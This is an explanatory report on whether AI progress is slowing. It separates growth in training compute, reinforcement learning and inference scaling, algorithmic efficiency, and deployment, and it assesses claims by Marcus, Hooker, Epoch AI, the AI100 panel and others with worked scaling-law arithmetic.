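# Is AI progress slowing? Scaling, algorithms, deployment and scientific discovery measured separately

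## What "AI progress is slowing" can mean

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what computer systems can do at tasks that require thought when people do them, and in what people get out of those systems. Since about 2020, most discussion of it has concerned large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous collections of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into chat assistants and, more recently, agents that carry out work on a computer. Researchers, investors and journalists have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether progress is slowing. Much of the disagreement arises because they cite different quantities, such as the computation that goes into a model, the model's test scores, or a company's return on its AI spending.

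### Terms

In pre-training, developers adjust an LLM's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the training text. They usually then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both phases, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pre-training compute grows with the size of the model and the amount of text.

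Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers a question or works on a task. It became a separate route to better results in late 2024, when OpenAI released a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, estimates that a model of similar scale without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to reach the same score on certain benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules). The benchmarks were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two sets of competition mathematics. All of them have short answers that a program can check, so the figure may not hold for drafting a contract or managing a project.

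Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method gets the same benchmark score from half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Researchers' measurements usually include gains from better training data too, because people outside a laboratory cannot easily separate them from gains from better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A laboratory that uses four times as much compute as it did two years earlier, with methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold.

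Deployment, finally, is the use of AI systems in ordinary work and products, as opposed to tests.

### Inputs to capability and uses of it

This report divides AI progress into four dimensions: scaling, algorithms and architecture, deployment, and scientific discovery. Scaling is growth in the resources that go into a model, mainly compute and data. Algorithms and architecture covers changes in method, from better training recipes to new network designs such as the transformer, which nearly all current LLMs use. Both are inputs to capability, which is what a model can do when tested. Deployment is a use of capability, and so is discovery, which is AI's contribution to new scientific results.

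The two sides can move at different speeds. A laboratory short of data may still improve its models through better methods. Businesses may keep finding uses for a model for years after its developer has stopped improving it, or may ignore a much better one because nobody has redesigned office procedures to use it. Use also feeds back into input, since laboratories use AI to develop further AI.

Even within a single dimension, the growth rate depends on which quantity is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found in its *Data Insights* for November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio implies that each unit of compute capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. People might call either quantity "compute" and therefore report quite different growth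 rates.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Slowing" can mean any of three things, none of which implies the others: each unit of input produces less improvement, capability improves less per year, or users' benefit grows less per year.

A small model with invented numbers shows how they come apart. Let a capability score P rise by k points for every tenfold increase in effective compute:

P = k × log₁₀(C × A)

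where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, both relative to a starting year. Suppose C grows fourfold a year and A threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, or 1.08 powers of ten, and with k = 10 the score rises by 10.8 points a year. Now let returns fall by a third, to k = 6.7. The yearly gain drops to 7.2 points, unless the laboratory pushes the growth of effective compute from twelvefold to about 42-fold a year, in which case an observer who looks only at scores sees no slowdown at all. Alternatively, leave k at 10 and let the growth of C fall from fourfold to twofold, perhaps because chips are scarce. The yearly gain falls to 7.8 points although returns have not changed.

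The formula also shows that "diminishing returns" is ambiguous. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further gain of k points takes ten times as much compute as the last, so returns per operation diminish from the start. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or data, follow a similar pattern. With an exponent of 0.05 on compute, for example, each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining error that training can remove. Diminishing returns of this kind are normal in the field. A fall in the return per tenfold increase would be news, but few people who say AI has hit a wall specify which kind they mean.

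Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown only in the growth of an input, compute. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds around a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. It expects investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns to proceed in steps, checking the revenue before each one. It estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If projects started 2.9 years apart and each took a year longer than the one before, the products would arrive 3.9 years apart, and the growth visible from outside would fall to about 1.8-fold a year. This argument does not depend on compute having become less useful.

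Benefit to users can grow faster or slower than test scores. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job without error in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A nine-point gain on a test of single steps might therefore look like a plateau even though it makes the agent much more reliable on longer jobs. On the other hand, a user who wants help with routine letters gains nothing from a model that has learned to solve harder mathematics problems.

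### Whether scaling leads to human-level AI

The best-known phrase in the dispute comes from "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a 2022 essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), Marcus described his earlier argument as the claim that scaling would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and that the field would need new architectures.

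That claim is about whether scaling will lead to AGI, not how fast AI is improving, so it fits none of the three senses of slowing. Capability could rise quickly for years and the claim could still be true, either because something other than scaling caused the rise or because AGI was still too far off. The claim is also hard to refute on any particular date. When Marcus writes that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't", an opponent can answer that it hasn't yet.

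Marcus's new evidence in 2026 was a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman bet that researchers would find another architecture that brought as large a gain as the transformer did over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an earlier design for handling text). Marcus reads this as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and it may well be one. But the remark itself concerns algorithms and architecture, where Altman predicted a large gain. He did not report that returns from scaling had begun to fall. Marcus also lists Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a model at Meta. Either could have causes inside the company unrelated to scaling.

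Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that most of the researchers polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that companies had reached a dead end in pursuing human-level intelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the association's report, made a different claim. He told Live Science that since soon after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, "the gains from scaling have been incremental and expensive". His claim is about the return per unit of input, and measurements could in principle prove him wrong.

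### The training runs of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next generation of models. Most of the detail concerned an OpenAI model codenamed Orion. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) relayed claims by OpenAI insiders that Orion did not reliably perform better than GPT-4. *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, gives a milder account, in which Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training but gained much less from the rest than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3.

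This is a claim about returns per unit of input. A model that has finished 20% of its training will have used five times as much compute by the end. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 involved a far larger multiple of compute by any published estimate. An unchanged scaling law would produce a smaller gain from a smaller multiple, so the milder version does not by itself show that returns had fallen. The stronger version would, if the insiders had compared the two models on a broad range of tasks, but the accounts are second-hand and include no scores.

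Much of the reports' credibility came from Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and perhaps the most prominent advocate of scaling. He told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to a new search for ideas. He was talking about pre-training, the phase that depends most on a growing supply of text. A laboratory could accept everything he said about it and still expect fast progress from RL or inference compute.

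*Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easily several quantities merge into one impression. It lists earlier reasons for suspecting such a wall. One is that improvements in the year or more since GPT-4 had been marginal, which concerns the rate of progress per year. Another is the shortage of good training data, which concerns an input. A third is that next-word prediction may have an intrinsic limit, which concerns how far progress can go, though the essay allows that RL might get past it. The list also includes rumours from people in the laboratories and the observation that popular benchmarks fail to measure what people care about, such as acting in the world over long periods. That last point is a reason to distrust the measurements, so it counts against reports of fast progress as much as against reports of slow progress.

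The most careful reply was *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published on 18 December 2024 by three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. They judged it premature to declare the end of model scaling, by which they meant building larger models on more data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had themselves been sceptical of scaling. Six months earlier they had published "AI scaling myths", which their *AI hype* page lists with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) called the December essay the most insightful he had seen on the subject in a long time. He summarised the view the industry had adopted instead as the belief that model scaling is dead and "inference scaling" will take its place.

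Narayanan and colleagues accepted half of that story. They thought inference scaling was real and likely to bring quick gains in the short run, but unevenly, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer. They gave little weight to what industry leaders said in either direction. They pointed out that Sutskever now headed a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, which had to persuade investors that it could compete with OpenAI or Google with far less capital. They suggested this might be why he had begun to talk about running out of data, a point others had made many times before. His statement could still be true despite this interest, and the same suspicion applies to executives who were raising money on the promise of more scaling.

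Their final argument separates the third sense of slowing from the other two. They held that AI's effect on the economy depends only weakly on improvements in capability, because the bottlenecks are the development of usable products and the pace of adoption. On that view, the news about Orion had little bearing on users. The argument needs evidence on adoption and productivity, which neither side of the Orion debate offered.

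### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of expectation, and many commentators found it underwhelming. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote that it landed "with a wet thud" and cited Marcus, who told The New Yorker that AI did not seem to be getting much better despite years of costly development.

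People reached this verdict by comparing one release with what they had hoped for. That comparison doesn't measure progress per year, because a company decides when to give a model a new number. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released several other models, including its first reasoning models. If a developer delivers the same total improvement in six releases instead of one, each release looks about a sixth as impressive, but the yearly rate stays the same. Estimating that rate means comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 over the 29 months between them, whereas most users first compared GPT-5 with the model they had been using the week before. Judging returns to scale would also require knowing how much training compute OpenAI had put into GPT-5, so the disappointment alone doesn't settle that question.

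### The AI100 report of November 2026

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts the same questions about the field every five years. Its third report, "AI Goes Mainstream", came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Constantin (2026) reported the panel's view of scaling under the headline *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, and many readers will have encountered the report as a claim that AI progress is slowing.

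The panel made several claims about different quantities. The claim in the headline concerns inputs. The panel says new high-quality data are running short and compute for the largest models costs too much. It expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. This shift from some inputs to others could raise the yearly rate of improvement, lower it or leave it the same.

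A second claim is about AI's economic benefit. Constantin reports that the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". That conclusion compares the benefit so far with a very large investment. Showing that the benefit is growing more slowly than before would require repeated measurements of productivity.

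The panel's view of the rate of progress was nearly the opposite of the headline. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve takeaways. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to bring as many surprises if that pace continues. In another, it credits AI with shortening the timescales of research, which is a claim about discovery. The panel also had a reason to be cautious about predicting limits to progress. *AI Goes Mainstream* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which announces a talk on the report at the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, lists as one topic why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

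The same institute publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, and its 2026 edition disagrees with Constantin's headline. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes capabilities as advancing quickly, while the ability to measure and manage them lags behind. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarizes the Index as finding that AI "isn't plateauing" and is accelerating, citing among other evidence that scores on coding benchmarks came close to human level within a year. The Index bases this on test results and adoption figures, whereas the AI100 panel based its warning about scaling on the supply of data and the cost of compute. Both can be right, provided that the benchmarks measure what they appear to measure. According to Mint, the Index also warns that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests do not always match developers' claims.

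## Records of training compute and spending

The disputes over Orion and GPT-5 were partly about how much training compute OpenAI had used, which OpenAI has not published for either model. Outsiders estimate it from whatever evidence they can find. Their estimates are good enough to establish a trend over several years, but often poor for any one recent model.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

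One method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer advertises for a chip, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. If a company runs 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst may know the number of chips from an announcement but have to guess the rest. At 30% utilisation the estimate falls to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 7.8 × 10²⁵. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) notes that advertised speeds also depend on the number format, since a chip performs more operations per second when it stores each number less precisely.

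The other method starts from the model and its training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. Training takes about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula works well when a developer publishes both numbers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them for their leading models. It also covers only pre-training. To estimate the compute used in RL, where a model writes many attempts at each task, an analyst would need to know how much text the model wrote.

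Even with full disclosure, people could disagree about what to count. A laboratory may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the large model's training compute belongs in the smaller model's total.

A factor-of-two error in the estimate for one model has a limited effect on a long trend. If the last point of a five-year series were twice too high, measured growth of fivefold a year would actually be about 4.4-fold. Consistent errors in one direction would be worse, and they could occur if the companies with the largest runs stopped disclosing anything about them.

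### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the total increase at roughly 10,000-fold. The table shows this growth alongside four related series.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
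| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | Epoch AI |

The series are roughly consistent with each other, although they do not cover exactly the same periods. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, the compute purchased grows about 5.2-fold a year. By this calculation, the growth came mostly from companies spending more, and much less from chips getting cheaper.

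Growth in chip sales, an input to AI development, has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived and companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT. Since then it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which means it still doubles every nine months.

The fivefold figure describes the five largest training runs at any time, and these did not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. Threefold growth over two and a half years is less than 1.6-fold a year, so compute growth slowed sharply after 2023 among the best models, but not among the largest runs.

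In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the fivefold annual trend, some company should by then have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company may have done so without disclosing it, or growth in the largest runs may have slowed. The public record for 2026 is too sparse to show which, so the fivefold trend is well supported up to mid-2025 and partly an extrapolation after that.

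### Diminishing returns and steady yearly gains

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), from OpenAI, gave companies a reason to spend this much. It reported that a language model's error falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, each taken separately, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. A common form of the law for compute is:

L = L∞ + aC^(−κ)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. L∞ is the part that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and κ come from fitting the curve to a series of training runs. Lu shows how the compute law follows from separate laws for model size and data. If error falls with exponent α in model size and β in data, and the developer divides compute between them optimally, then κ = αβ/(α + β), which is always smaller than both α and β.

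With κ = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error, L − L∞, by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving that error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that the graphs in the 2020 paper made this easy to miss. Both axes were logarithmic and the software had cropped and stretched them, so a slow decline looked like a steady fall towards zero error.

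At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases a millionfold in 8.6 years, and each year's growth removes about 7.7% of the remaining reducible error. The return on each added unit of compute falls sharply over that period. If a run in the starting year uses one unit of compute and leaves 100 points of reducible error, the first year's growth adds 4 units and removes 7.7 points, while the fifth year's growth adds 2,500 units and removes 5.6 points. Each unit added in the fifth year therefore removes less than an eight-hundredth as much error as one added in the first, but the total removed that year is only about a quarter smaller.

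Progress can therefore stay steady despite steep diminishing returns, as long as inputs keep multiplying. Critics who cite the diminishing returns may be looking at the same curve as enthusiasts who cite the steady progress.

The numbers depend heavily on κ. Lu uses 0.063 in an illustration, and at that value halving the reducible error takes about 60,000 times the compute instead of a million times. Loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. A model with 11% less reducible error predicts text somewhat better, but we can't tell from the formula whether it can debug a program that the previous model couldn't.

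### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which made it possible to test the claim that returns to pre-training had fallen. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted the relation between pre-training compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released all eight within eight months of 2024, so methods had little time to improve between them. tmychow then extended the line to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the line.

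That counts against the stronger version of the Orion story, in which the extra compute produced no reliable gains. But OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 about two years after GPT-4 and presumably used better methods and data. If those improvements contributed to its score, the extra compute contributed less than the line implies, and returns to compute could have fallen modestly.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used about 100 times more than the last. It attributes the change to the methods behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training, the later phase that includes RL, far more productive. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about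 tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches the performance that had previously taken about $200 million of pre-training.

These figures are rough. A footnote in the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million or so, which is more than twice the sum in the example. Epoch AI also stresses that it counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. *Epoch AI's Our latest work* lists a March 2026 newsletter reporting that final training runs make up less than half of such spending. A company could therefore release a model trained with less compute than its predecessor while using much more compute overall.

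GPT-5 was probably not a larger training run, so the disappointment with it is weak evidence about the returns to larger runs. Transformer, a publication on AI, attributes the pause in pre-training growth to two temporary causes. Companies needed time to build bigger data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, also finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, while extra compute in pre-training still helps.

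### Whether the gain from RL can happen only once

RL compute grew quickly because it started from almost nothing. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, raising RL to 10 units increases the total by 9%. The next tenfold increase, to 100 units, nearly doubles the total, and the one after that, to 1,000 units, multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a laboratory would make all three increases in a year. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much beyond another year. After that, RL has to grow with the overall compute budget, as pre-training does.

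On this argument, the scale-up of RL would speed up progress only while it lasted, but the gains would remain. If RL doubled the yearly rate of progress for two years, models would stay two years ahead of the old trend after the rate returned to normal. An observer might correctly call that drop in the rate a slowdown, even though models would be no worse than they would have been without RL.

The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility of a harder limit on what RL can achieve. It describes an experiment that compared models before and after RL, allowing each many attempts at a problem. The RL-trained model did better with few attempts, but the original model caught up when given enough. Increasing RL from 150 to 450 training steps lowered the point at which the original caught up. This may be because RL mainly helps a model quickly find solutions it could already reach by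 luck. If the pattern held at any scale, RL alone could not greatly expand the range of problems a model can solve. However, a few hundred training steps are limited evidence about runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, has argued that much of the recent improvement in AI comes from longer reasoning at the time of use, known as inference. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning at every use. If better performance requires ten times as much computation per answer, benchmark progress overstates what users can afford. However, *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Because an expensive method can become affordable within a couple of years,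 inference costs delay the benefit more than they cancel it. They remain a serious constraint at the frontier, where nobody has yet had time to cut the price.

As of November 2026, the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The slowdown that the one-off argument predicts should have begun to show by then, so this is some evidence against an early end to the gains. It does not refute the mechanism, because laboratories may have offset a slower scale-up of RL with larger models, better methods or more inference, and they do not publish how much compute goes to each.

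### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who served on the AI100 panel, made the broadest argument against relying on compute in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She says the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions, letting them look up documents, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. She also argues that the belief in scale has shut universities out of the field and encouraged companies to stop publishing.

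Her best-known evidence is a set of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). To show that these were not isolated cases, she examined two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. She took the best model under 13 billion parameters on each day and found a growing number of larger models that scored below it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) had already presented the same analysis.

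Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text (C ≈ 6ND), so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Meta reported about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama-3 8B, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. BLOOM's developers reported about 366 billion, which gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama-3 8B therefore used nearly twice as much training compute as BLOOM, despite being smaller, and the fact that it outperforms such a model is not evidence that compute doesn't matter. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor publish, noted that models were generally getting smaller while developers trained them for longer.

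The Falcon comparison is more reliable. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023, and its developers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama-3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed it with roughly a fifth of the compute. One company's newer recipe therefore beat another company's older one by a wide margin, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. This is not evidence that extra compute had stopped helping, which would require comparing models of the same generation made by the same methods. In tmychow's comparison of the Llama 3 family, scores rose with compute.

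Her leaderboard count has a related weakness. It compares the best small model at each date with every large model, including old and badly made ones, so the number of large models that score lower will tend to grow whenever small models improve. If compute were becoming less useful, the gap between the best large and best small models of the same date should close. That comparison is also difficult, because distillation lets a small model benefit from a large model's training without that compute being counted in the small model's total.

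Her criticism of the scaling laws is stronger than her examples. She argues that they reliably predict only the pre-training loss, and that performance on actual tasks often changes irregularly as compute grows. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her calling the task results "murky or inconsistent". The statistical support is also weak, because many fits use only a handful of models. An investor who pays for ten times the compute can therefore forecast the loss fairly well but can hardly forecast the commercial value. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions from scaling in either direction, including the prediction that its gains are about to end.

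Her 2024 paper put the central idea more carefully: improvements in optimisation and architecture determine the rate of return on a unit of compute. This doesn't imply that scaling will end. Better methods make each unit of compute worth more, so a company has a reason to buy more units even though it could manage with fewer.

### Limits of power, chips and money

Even if returns hold, fivefold growth must eventually end, and the size of the largest data centres gives a rough idea of when. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, some nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for November 2026. A company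 could still be on the trend then, but it would need computing capacity equal to that of the largest known site for nearly three months to train a single model.

Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year. A training run that kept to the compute trend would by then need 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take Hyperion about seven months. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Once run length stops growing 1.4-fold a year, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies buy chips faster. They could also spread a run over several sites,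 or use less precise arithmetic to get more operations from the same chips.

Power constrains how fast the sites can grow. The largest now approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. If they do, electricity may not limit growth before the end of the decade, but the projection does not guarantee that the necessary power stations and grid connections will be built.

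Chip supply grows unevenly. Epoch AI reported in November that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the entire capacity of Colossus 2. The long-term outlook for the chips themselves is less favourable. According to an article in Asterisk, Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per dollar, has either stalled or will soon meet physical limits, depending on the measure.

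Money may run out first. If Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025 and costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a training run would cost $21 billion in 2028 and about $260 billion in 2030. Dubach, writing when Hooker's essay appeared, put the large cloud companies' new commitments to AI hardware at $500 billion, but that money has to last for years and pays for equipment that will serve customers as well as train models. A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects training compute to keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, when each leading company would be running a 5-gigawatt training system at a cost of at least $50 billion a year. After that, the commenter expects compute to grow not much faster than chip performance per dollar.

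With flat budgets and chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the scaling law implies that added compute would remove about 2% of the reducible error each year at κ = 0.05, compared with 7.7% if compute grew fivefold a year. Lu concludes that continued scaling depends on repeated doublings of efficiency in hardware, software and algorithms, since these determine how much useful computation a fixed budget can buy. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are harder to measure than growth in compute, because no one can count them in chips or dollars.

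## Statistical estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers outside the laboratories infer algorithmic efficiency from public data on finished models. They use each model's estimated training compute, measured capability and release date to work out how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. Their central estimates of the efficiency gain range from about threefold to nearly 60-fold a year. The share of AI's progress attributed to larger training runs depends on which estimate is used.

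### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed capability

The more direct method fixes a score on some test and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher plots the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fits a line. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score.

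*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second released about seven and a half months after the first. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold, per year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

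In 2020, OpenAI researchers used the method on image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that such estimates can change about tenfold depending on which score the researcher fixes as the threshold. Better methods seem to have contributed little when early methods can reach the threshold with a little more compute, and nearly everything when early methods might need an astronomical amount.

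### Fitting one formula to all models

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by fitting a single formula to every model at once. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, describes this as averaging over thresholds. But this method requires a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231. Their measure of capability was the loss on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

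L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, written L∞ in the previous section, and A, B, α and β are constants. Replacing N with N × e^(g₁t) and D with D × e^(g₂t), where t is years since a reference date, lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more as time passes. Fitting this formula to the models yields the growth rates g₁ and g₂. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g₁ + g₂) years.

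The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Of about 90 versions of the formula tested, the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues warn that they observed no compute saving close to that size between actual models in their data. They also tested whether the rate of improvement had changed by letting it differ before and after a cutoff year. The later rate was faster for every cutoff from 2016 to 2020, usually by a small margin. The data were too sparse to detect a modest change, but they show no sign that improvement had slowed by 2023.

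### Separating compute from methods

Developers increased compute and improved their methods during the same years, so a regression has trouble telling which of the two raised capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round this by looking at families of models. They measured capability on a single scale that combines 38 benchmarks, the basis of the ECI, and used the formula

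C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the return on compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

They first estimated k using four models from each of Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models in a family shared a training recipe but differed in compute, so b was the same and the slope of capability against log compute gave k, which averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier. If b rises by 0.297, a developer can lower ln F by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and still reach the same score. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year.

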